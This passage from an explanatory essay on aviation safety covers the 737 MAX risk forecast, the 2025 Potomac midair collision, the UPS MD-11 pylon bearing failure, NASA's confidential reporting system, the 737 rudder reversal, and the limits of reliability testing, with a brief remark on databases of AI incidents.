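The time needed for the fix was uncertain too. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020, almost two years after the forecast. Some of that time went to problems discovered during the grounding, so the software alone might have taken less. At the forecast's average rate, one more crash would have been expected in two years of flying.

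The MAX's record also suggests the forecast was too optimistic. The forecast implied an average of one crash every two years over the fleet's whole life, but two MAXs crashed in less than two years of service, while the fleet was still small. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with 99 crews in 100 coping. The Columbian reported that an independent review, which Congress later required, criticized the FAA's method for using subjective judgments in place of data.

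Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the agency's December 2018 decision not to ground the MAX, telling the House committee that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the agency had "rolled the dice" with the public's safety. Regulators often let an aircraft type fly with temporary precautions while its manufacturer prepares a repair, and Dickson had a point about speed, since nine days is fast for a directive.

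But the precaution was weak, because it depended on pilots recognizing how MCAS behaved. When the Comet returned to service in 1954, nobody knew why the first one had broken up over the sea. In December 2018 the FAA knew which system to worry about, and naming MCAS in the directive would have taken almost no effort. In the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the majority's staff blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

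### Seventy-five feet above the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter just before it was due to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

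The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the fullest account. The jet was heading for runway 1 when the controller, who needed more space between arrivals there, asked its crew to use runway 33 instead. Aircraft landing on runway 33 cross the Potomac at low altitude. Helicopter Route 4 followed the river's east bank beneath them, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that altitude, directly over the shoreline, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted toward the middle of the river.

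The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. That night one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. When the controller first pointed out the jet, it was 6.5 nautical miles from the helicopter and one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported it in sight without having positively identified it. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots had pressed the transmit switch and blocked most of the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter's altitude limit. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

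Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar had recorded 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 390 a month. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Radar cannot show whether the pilots had each other in sight, so many of the 15,214 may have been uneventful. But of 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 went above the altitude limit at least once.

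Airline pilots had also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters around the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. In April 2024, one pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and suggested better separation between airplanes and helicopters.

The most specific warning came from the control tower. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, controllers formed a working group on helicopter traffic, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295. Members said the idea came up again in later years, and one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or the answers, so the evidence for them comes from interviews and testimony.

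In 2022 the group proposed a smaller change, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more careful. One was the place where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office declined, explaining that hotspots were for movement on the ground and that its specifications for this kind of chart did not include them.

### Why nobody moved the route

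The FAA had the authority to change the route at any time, and it had more of the evidence than anyone else. Its rules required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, but it could not produce a record of one. An automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft can pass very close under visual separation without breaking any.

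Other organizations had only part of the evidence. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's radar-based counts. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, and its near-miss system held no reports from the area. Tower controllers had become used to making a difficult operation work as traffic grew. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

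The FAA had also declined to require a receiver that might have helped. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their positions, a function called ADS-B Out. The receiver, called ADS-B In, lets pilots see other traffic on a display. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require traffic displays with alerts on air tours in crowded areas. In November 2024 the FAA replied that current requirements "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety". That exchange concerned air tours rather than airliners, but the NTSB had also argued for ADS-B In more generally, especially near airports.

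Two months later, the jet's crew had only an older collision-avoidance system. It announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact, without indicating where to look. In the NTSB's simulation, a system using ADS-B In would have given a first warning 59 seconds before impact, with the helicopter's direction and distance.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause first cited the FAA for where it placed the route, for not reviewing it, and for not acting on recommendations. It also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply visual separation effectively, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to inform pilots about altimeter errors.

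### After the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision. Six weeks later, on March 14, 2025, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It also ended visual separation within five nautical miles of the airport, according to the US Department of Transportation. In January 2026, the FAA (2026) made the helicopter restrictions permanent, with an exception for essential operations.

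In March 2026 the FAA looked beyond Washington and announced limits on visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace, after finding in its own data that the practice did not provide enough protection. One of its examples was a near miss at San Antonio that February, when a police helicopter turned away from an American Airlines jet about to land. The FAA made the limits permanent in November, as Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent*. This time the agency had acted on a near miss, although 67 deaths had already drawn attention to the hazard.

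In September 2026 the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's responses to its 33 new recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). These included the FAA's position on requiring ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). At the NTSB's hearing, an FAA official had said the agency supported such a requirement. In November a National Academies report called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) described an unresolved conflict over helicopter route altitudes 21 months after the collision.

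Congress took longer than the FAA. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the House rejected it. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10, CBS News reported. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the civilian provisions in November but left the military's obligations unsettled. The negotiators announced a final deal on December 7, 2026, but neither chamber had yet voted on it.

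The deal would require ADS-B In by December 31, 2031, wherever aircraft must already use ADS-B Out (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Military aircraft could no longer turn off their broadcasts on routine or proficiency flights (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). If Congress passes the bill and every operator meets the deadline, the equipment will be in place almost seven years after the collision.

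### A bearing that Boeing thought could break safely

On November 4, 2025, UPS Flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu with a full load of fuel. As the MD-11 freighter's nose lifted, the left engine came off, along with the pylon that holds it to the wing. The aircraft cleared the airport fence but could not climb, and hit power lines and buildings. The three crew members and eleven people on the ground died in the crash, and a twelfth person on the ground died 51 days later.

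Metallurgists found that a bearing in the pylon's rear mount, a metal ball inside a ring called a race, had split in two. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started around the race's whole circumference, at the edge of a groove on its inner surface. They covered about 75% of the broken surface, and the remaining metal then broke under load. The lugs holding the bearing had also broken. An NTSB animation, described in AVweb's *NTSB*, showed the race cracking first.

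Boeing had known for years that these races could break. It took over responsibility for the aircraft when it acquired McDonnell Douglas in 1997. It sent operators a service letter about the fractures in 2008 and revised it in 2011, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). In the revision, Boeing described four failures on three aircraft, all starting at the same groove. The company had reviewed the problem and decided that it "would not result in a safety of flight condition".

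Boeing nevertheless told operators to check whether the race had begun to stick out beyond the lugs, as part of a visual inspection normally due every 60 months. The check could find a race that had already broken in two and moved apart, but was much less likely to find a crack that was still growing. Boeing also offered a new bearing without the groove, but recommended it only when an old bearing was no longer serviceable, and mechanics could still fit another of the old type.

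Like the service bulletins on the DC-10's cargo door, the letters were not binding. Chihoon Shin, the NTSB's lead investigator, told a hearing in May 2026 that UPS had reviewed them and decided no further action was needed. UPS said in its presentation that it had adopted revisions to the maintenance manual, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Both statements can be true, because an airline can add an inspection to its manual without replacing any bearings.

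Boeing's conclusion mattered because the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive only if it finds an unsafe condition. It is not clear how far the FAA examined that conclusion. The NTSB was still reviewing the correspondence between Boeing and the FAA when it published its update.

McDonnell Douglas had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about this kind of failure. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, lost its left engine and pylon on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The NTSB found that maintenance workers had damaged the pylon while using a forklift to reattach the engine. In a 1980 service bulletin, McDonnell Douglas called failures of the bearing race a "safety of flight condition". Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was surprising Boeing had not used the same words in 2011.

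After the Louisville crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11, the DC-10 and the related MD-10. Inspectors found bearing problems on other aircraft, and several operators found cracks in their pylons, according to FLYING's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing*. These discoveries suggest that a sufficiently thorough compulsory inspection would have found problems before anyone died. UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026, while some other carriers kept theirs.

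The NTSB held the May hearing to gather facts and had not determined a probable cause. Investigators also had to consider maintenance, since the aircraft had come out of a six-week overhaul 17 days before the crash. Their final report could shift some of the responsibility between Boeing, UPS and the company that did the overhaul. Whatever it concludes, the 2011 letter reached operators more than fourteen years before the bearing in Louisville broke.

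### Would anyone have picked these warnings out?

People who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and accident investigations are especially prone to it. An investigator who knows which bearing broke can search the files for that bearing and will often find a letter about it, but has little reason to look for letters about parts that never caused a crash. It is fairer to ask whether someone who had all the warnings, but didn't know what came next, would have singled this one out, and what they would have had to give up to act on it.

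The MAX forecast stood out at the time because one aircraft had already crashed and FAA staff had estimated how many more would follow. Hindsight can still distort judgments of the decision to keep flying. By the FAA's estimate, a second crash that winter was unlikely, and if Boeing had finished the software fix first, few people would have heard of the forecast. The omission of MCAS from the directive is easier to criticize without relying on hindsight. The FAA was relying on pilots to protect passengers until the fix arrived, so it had good reason to tell them what they might face.

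The count of 15,214 close approaches in Washington is less damning than it looks, because analysts produced it only after the collision, when they knew which airport to examine and which kinds of aircraft to compare. It amounts to 1.6% of the airport's commercial operations in that period, and without a standard definition of "too close" nobody could say whether that was unusual. Helicopters had also been using much the same routes since 1986, and officials could easily have seen the decades without such a collision as proof that the arrangement worked.

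One measure that did allow comparison between airports left out conflicts at the altitude where airliners crossed Route 4. It counted how often collision-avoidance systems instructed pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft was too close. The systems do not issue these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, because they would produce too many nuisance alarms near the ground. The airport looked fairly safe by this measure, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights nearby from February 2020 to February 2025, against a national average of 21.7. It ranked 114th among 257 airports. The FAA knew about the 900-foot limit and had no good reason to be reassured by the ranking.

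The controllers' warnings are much stronger evidence, because the controllers didn't know what would happen when they gave them. They named three places, and the collision happened at one of them. Anyone with the helicopter chart and the angle of the approach could also have worked out the 75-foot gap. Closing the route meant that police and medical helicopters needed another way through, but the FAA closed it within six weeks of the deaths. When a precaution is that practical, a warning can be worth acting on even if most warnings like it come to nothing.

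Boeing's letter about the bearing probably stood out least. Four races had broken without an engine falling off, and the company's judgment seemed right for more than fourteen years after the 2011 revision. We would need to know how many similar letters had described faults that never hurt anyone to judge whether this one should have alarmed an airline. But the strongest evidence against Boeing was available in 2011. All four races had failed at the same groove, which points to a weakness in the design, and McDonnell Douglas had already treated such a failure as dangerous. Boeing had a bearing without the groove and could have recommended it for every aircraft at its next major overhaul.

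Investigators of the Washington collision wanted people to recognize such patterns before an accident. They recommended that the FAA set an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of these encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in a near miss. Helicopter operators had been largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners' cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

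## Learning without deaths: confidential reports, flight data and the 737 rudder

Airlines and regulators collect a great deal of information about accidents that almost happened. Pilots report their own mistakes confidentially, computers check data from flights that landed normally, and committees look for hazards across the industry. This work is the best evidence that aviation does not learn only from fatal crashes, although much of it began after such a crash.

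### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and rough air. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only nearer the airport. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge, according to NASA (2021).

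United told its own pilots about the near miss. No system existed for passing such details to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Linda Connell, who later directed the system NASA set up, says in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safety through confidentiality* that United also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information.

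The FAA opened a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said pilots would not send reports to the agency that could punish them. So the FAA agreed to pay NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened on April 15, 1976.

Anyone in aviation can send NASA a report. At least two analysts read it, and the staff remove anything that could identify the sender before adding the report to a database. If the danger looks urgent, they alert whoever can deal with it. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and sent 36 alerts.

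The FAA may not use a report to NASA against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

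People also report for reasons other than immunity, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA. Some pilots, for example, reported blinding glare from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. NASA issued an alert, the warnings reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors' operator eventually repositioned them without a crash having to happen first.

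But NASA cannot make anyone act on a report. Airline pilots reported close calls with helicopters around Washington for years before the 2025 collision, and the helicopter route stayed where it was. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it.

### Data from flights that landed safely

Pilots can report only what they notice, so airlines also monitor flight data. After an ordinary flight, the airline copies the data from a recorder, and software flags any moment when the aircraft went outside set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast. One fast approach may mean little, but dozens at the same airport can lead an analyst to check whether the procedure there is at fault. Airlines usually restrict who can match a flight to its crew, for much the same reason that NASA removes names.

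Since about 2008 the FAA and the industry have pooled this information with voluntary reports and other records. By 2018 the contributors accounted for 99% of US airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). This pooling helped uncover a problem with terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. As of early 2009, no crew had ever flown a controllable aircraft into the ground with a working system aboard, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). But voluntary reports revealed that the systems sometimes gave false alerts, and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. Analysts worked out what was triggering the false alerts, and the industry made two changes that reduced them. Without the reports, the industry might have learned of the problem only after a crew ignored a genuine alert.

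Someone at each airline has to act on such findings, so the FAA required every scheduled US airline to have a safety management system by March 2018. The airline must name an executive responsible for safety, look for hazards, decide what to do about each one, check whether the remedy works, and train its staff. The FAA gives the example of a crew that abandons a takeoff because the tail has struck the runway. The airline finds that the passengers were probably sitting too far to one end, so it has flight attendants count them and confirm that they are evenly spread before departure. It then checks whether this has solved the problem. In effect, the airline goes through the learning loop by itself after an event too small for a national investigation. FAA inspectors check the system, but it still depends on the airline's judgment of which hazards are serious.

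### A target of 80 percent

The most ambitious attempt to prevent accidents before they happened began after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in the 30 months to January 1997, killing 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to try to achieve it.

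Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). Groups of experts studied one kind of accident at a time. The first group examined ten crashes in which pilots had flown a working aircraft into the ground, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and listed 106 possible remedies. Another group discarded those that were too expensive, too slow or impractical. Analysts then weighted every accident in a historical set by its severity and estimated how much each remedy would have reduced the risk of each accident. Members adopted the best remedies voluntarily. By October 2007 they had completed 40 of 65 projects.

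The team measures its progress by "fatality risk", the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. According to ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, analysts add up the share of people aboard who died in each accident, then divide the total by the number of flights. The ValuJet crash counts as 1, because everyone died. United 811, on which nine of the 355 people aboard died, counts as 0.025. A freighter crash that kills both pilots, the only people aboard, also counts as 1, so this measure gives cargo crews more weight than benefit-cost analysis does.

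From 1987 to 2000, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone aboard or destroyed the aircraft. Together they were equivalent to losing 43.9 full planeloads in about 118 million departures, or 0.37 per million. Loss of control in flight accounted for 26.4 of those planeloads, and flying into the ground for 8.5. Eliminating these two kinds of accident would have almost met the 80% target.

Matthews gave an estimate that the team's projects had removed 73% of the historical risk by late 2007. The FAA reports that fatality risk actually fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. The improvement lasted. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 full planeloads lost over 23 years, or 0.6 a year, compared with 3.1 a year earlier. That is a fall of about 81%, before any adjustment for changes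 in traffic.

The team probably deserves only part of the credit. It started after an unusually bad few years, so some improvement was likely anyway. Flying was also getting safer worldwide, and MIT's *Study* estimates that the risk of death per boarding has fallen by about 7% a year since the late 1960s, which would cut it by about half in ten years. An 83% fall is much larger than that, but nobody can say which remedies produced it. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) warned early on that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single remedy was working, and that the causes of past accidents might not predict future ones.

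Much of the team's early success also came from studying old crashes more thoroughly, so that success is weak evidence that aviation can learn without crashes. The move to incident data began with a group working on runway collisions. By 2018, the team's latest 22 measures had all come from the pooled data. Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team* reports that the industry is now bringing this team and others together under a US Aviation Safety Team.

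### The rudder that moved the wrong way

The Boeing 737's rudder shows how much investigators can learn when an aircraft and its crew survive. On March 3, 1991, United Flight 585, a 737, went out of control on its approach to Colorado Springs and crashed, killing all 25 people aboard. On September 8, 1994, USAir Flight 427, also a 737, went out of control and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Investigators had the wreckage and recorders from both aircraft, but for years they could not establish why either had crashed.

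The rudder is the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. On the 737, the pilots' pedals moved it through a hydraulic unit whose valve had two slides, one inside the other. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) sets out what the board thinks happened. The outer slide jammed against its housing, away from its neutral position. When a pilot pushed a pedal hard, the linkage inside the unit bent and let the inner slide travel too far. The valve then sent hydraulic fluid the wrong way, and the rudder swung in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

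A pilot would have struggled to work this out in time. As USAir 427 rolled left, its first officer would naturally have pushed the right pedal, and about 50 pounds of pressure was enough to hold the rudder to the left. The pilots also pulled back to maintain altitude, which put more load on the wings. About two seconds after the rudder moved, the aircraft was flying too slowly for its other controls to overcome the roll.

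A temperature difference or dirt in the fluid could have jammed the valve, and the NTSB found that such a jam might leave no obvious physical trace. The recorders did not log the position of the rudder or the force on the pedals. The NTSB blamed the FAA for not requiring better recorders and said this had significantly hampered the investigators. The available evidence could also fit Boeing's explanation that the USAir crew had pushed the left pedal by mistake and held it there.

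On June 9, 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 was descending toward Richmond, Virginia, with 53 people aboard. The captain felt a bump on the right rudder pedal, and soon afterward the 737 yawed and rolled sharply to the right. The captain "stood pretty hard" on the left pedal, turned the control wheel left and added power on the right engine. The pilots then switched off the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections, and the aircraft was flying normally within seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s* credits new training for the recovery. The speed of about 250 knots probably helped too, because the wing controls can counter a deflected rudder better at higher speeds.

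Investigators now had a pilot who could describe how the pedal had felt. The captain said it was stiffer than normal and did not seem to respond. Investigators also had the aircraft, and they flew it again two weeks later with the captain aboard, according to NTSB Reports (1996), a website that republishes the board's records. The yaw damper was an obvious possible cause because mechanics had misadjusted it and its wiring was damaged, but in those flight conditions it could move the rudder only about 3.7 degrees to the right. The test pilots tried several rudder movements while the captain had the controls. After one of 6 degrees, the captain said "that was more like it", but added that the rudder had felt stiffer and less effective in the real event.

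That October investigators subjected the hydraulic unit from USAir 427 to extreme temperature differences, and the valve jammed. Boeing's engineers studied the data and discovered through further tests that a jam could reverse the rudder. In November the board deliberately jammed the valves of three units and measured how far from neutral the outer slide had to be, as a percentage of its full travel, before the rudder stalled or reversed:

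| Hydraulic unit | Jammed toward "extend" | Jammed toward "retract" |
|---|---|---|
| Newly made | 38% | 54% |
| USAir 427 | 12% | 41% |
| Eastwind 517 | 17% | 30% |

The units from the two aircraft that had gone out of control were more prone to reversal than the new one. But the test covered only three units, and it does not prove that either valve jammed in flight. The board's simulation of the Eastwind flight also assumed a reversal and then checked that the result matched the recorded motion. The case was therefore circumstantial, and the board called a reversal "most likely" in all three events.

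It was still a better explanation than Boeing's. The company cited four other incidents, between 1986 and 1997, in which startled 737 pilots had briefly used the controls in opposite directions, but all four crews had kept control and landed. It also pointed to drivers who mistake the accelerator for the brake and press harder as the car speeds up. The NTSB replied that pilots use a different foot for each rudder pedal, with the control column between their legs. It added that a driver who pushes ever harder on what ought to be the correct pedal is more like a pilot facing a reversed rudder. The Eastwind captain's memory of pushing left while the aircraft went right supports the board.

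Boeing redesigned the valve. The NTSB expected this to prevent the same kind of reversal, but found that the rudder system still lacked reliable protection against other failures.

Investigators might never have looked closely at the Eastwind flight without the earlier deaths. The same captain had felt similar bumps on the same aircraft on May 14. Mechanics replaced the hydraulic unit and returned the aircraft to service that day. They handled two more rudder complaints in early June in much the same way. According to NTSB Reports, the board opened its investigation because of previous rudder problems on 737s, including the USAir crash.

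### Do airlines learn from near misses?

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) tested this statistically in *Learning from Complexity*, using data on US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They compared each airline's accidents and incidents over three years with its rate in the following year. An incident is an event that affected safety, or could have, without causing a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. Airlines with more accidents and incidents in the three years had a lower rate the next year, after allowing for size, age, profits and other factors, but the effect was small. Each additional accident or incident was associated with 0.041 fewer per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

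The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan measured it with the formula −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each cause's share of the total. An airline whose events all have the same cause scores zero, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. An airline whose score was one standard deviation higher had 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a difference equal to about two-fifths of the average rate. Their explanation is that managers blame the pilot and stop there when every event looks like pilot error, but look deeper when the causes differ. One airline executive told them about a pilot who took off without de-icing and a maintenance crew that forgot to replace engine covers. The airline eventually traced both errors to its pressure for on-time departures.

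Most of these results combine accidents with incidents, but the effect also appears for incidents alone. One standard deviation more variety in past incidents was associated with about 0.77 fewer later incidents per 100,000 departures, a little under half the average rate. This is good evidence that airlines can learn from events that were not accidents, although fewer incidents may not mean fewer crashes. The largest airlines did not benefit from variety, and seemed to improve instead with the experience and technology of the whole industry.

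In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. According to a university press release, *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), airlines paid attention to fires and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before, but tended to overlook faulty cockpit displays, false alarms and poor handling of the aircraft after touchdown.

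A near miss can even make people less careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. Schneier quotes their research in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

### Does it take a crash to recognize a near miss?

For his book *Close Calls* (2014), Carl Macrae watched safety investigators deal with this problem at five large airlines and two safety agencies in Britain and Australia. In a review published by the London School of Economics (LSE), Downer contrasts a near miss that anyone could recognize with one that might go unnoticed. In 1989 a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel by a few feet, and guests ran screaming into the street. A controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may come just as close to disaster without noticing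 or leaving any record. Macrae calls near misses a "less pure seam" than accidents, because investigators have to judge from faint and ambiguous signs which ones matter.

A useful test is whether a safeguard or luck prevented the accident. If a pilot descends too low and the terrain warning sounds in time, the system has worked, though the airline may still want to know why the pilot was low. If the aircraft misses a mountain only by luck, as United's did in 1974, the next crew may hit it. To apply this test, investigators need to know what could have gone wrong, and they learn much of that from past crashes.

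There is some truth in the reply that near misses are useful only because earlier crashes showed people what to look for. The results of Madsen and colleagues and the history of the Eastwind aircraft before June 9 both support it. This suggests that an industry that has had few accidents will find near misses harder to interpret, which is a problem for anyone compiling a database of AI incidents.

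But the reply goes too far if it means that somebody must die before each new danger is discovered. United understood the ambiguous clearance at Dulles before the TWA crash but lacked a way to get other people to act. Pilots knew without a crash that they could not see through the glare from a solar plant. And analysts found the problem of false terrain alerts by checking how the alerts, a remedy for an older kind of crash, were working.

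Some safety improvements depended less on studying failures. Airlines bought jets mainly because they were faster and could carry more people, but jet engines also fail less often than the piston engines they replaced. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates from earlier research that cover the switch to jets. Between 1957–60 and 1966–70, American's rate fell from 24.8 to 7.7 accidents per million departures, and Pan Am's fell from 40.3 to 15.4. United's rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.6, and Delta's hardly changed, although both airlines were also switching to jets. Better engines therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Jets also brought new dangers, such as the metal fatigue in the cabin that destroyed at least one Comet.

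## Concorde and nuclear reactors: too few accidents to learn from

Crash investigations and near-miss programs both need a large fleet. Analysts could find the false terrain alerts in the airlines' pooled data because thousands of aircraft with similar equipment were flying every day. Nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners have never existed in such numbers. John Downer argues that engineers therefore cannot make them as safe as ordinary airliners, or find out how safe they are. Downer makes this argument about reactors in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and extends it in the book *Rational Accidents* (2024) to other technologies that could fail catastrophically, such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

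### A billion hours without a failure

The FAA requires each type of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", meaning that it should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

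Nobody can show by testing that a system meets this requirement. Downer cites a calculation that a single unit would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years, or a billion hours. Even that would not give much confidence. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in any hour, its chance of surviving *n* hours is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or very nearly e^(−*pn*). To set an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, an engineer finds the value at which a test with no failures would be only 5% likely. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = 3.0, so the limit is 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. For a limit of one in a billion, *n* must be three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand units running side by side would take 342 years, and a single failure among them would add about 200 more.

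The world's jet airliners have not yet flown that long. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 1,969 million flight hours since 1959, excluding aircraft built in China and the former Soviet Union. If a particular failure had never happened in that time, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per billion hours. Downer writes that service records have confirmed the regulators' predictions. That is fair for whole aircraft, because showing a rate below one per ten million hours takes only 30 million hours without a failure, and the world's fleet flew 78 million in 2025. But the records cannot confirm the predictions for each system separately.

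### Multiplying small numbers

Since engineers cannot test a whole system for long enough, they test its parts and use the results to calculate the system's chance of failure. Suppose they find in laboratory tests that a component has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing over a given period. If an aircraft carries two, and either can do the job alone, the chance of losing both is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million.

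The multiplication is valid only if the two components fail independently. Suppose that in one failure out of a hundred, whatever stopped the first component also stops the second. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is a hundred times the calculated figure. To trust that figure, an engineer would have to know that far fewer than one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause. Finding that out by experiment would take about as long as testing the whole system.

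*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives examples of shared causes of failure that nobody had considered. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The crew glided out of the ash, restarted the engines and landed at Jakarta. In June 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down too, and the rocket broke apart.

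Backups also need a device to detect a failure and switch over. Engineers cannot protect that device with a backup in the same way, because the backup would need another device to manage the switch.

Tests have a related weakness, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they know what all those ways are. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, they fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they still argue about which species to use, how many and at what speed. De Havilland's cabin tests misled the company for this kind of reason. A small mismatch does little harm in most engineering, but it matters more at very high reliability. Each extra nine in a reliability figure, such as going from 99.99%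 to 99.999%, means allowing for events ten times rarer, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. He uses the term "rational accident" for an accident that results from a reasonable but mistaken belief about a design.

The FAA does not depend on multiplication alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. Because software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, the FAA asks manufacturers to develop the most critical software by the strictest methods, rather than to give a failure rate for it. These are sensible ways of dealing with the limits Downer describes, but they do not measure how much risk is left.

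### Why airliners are reliable anyway

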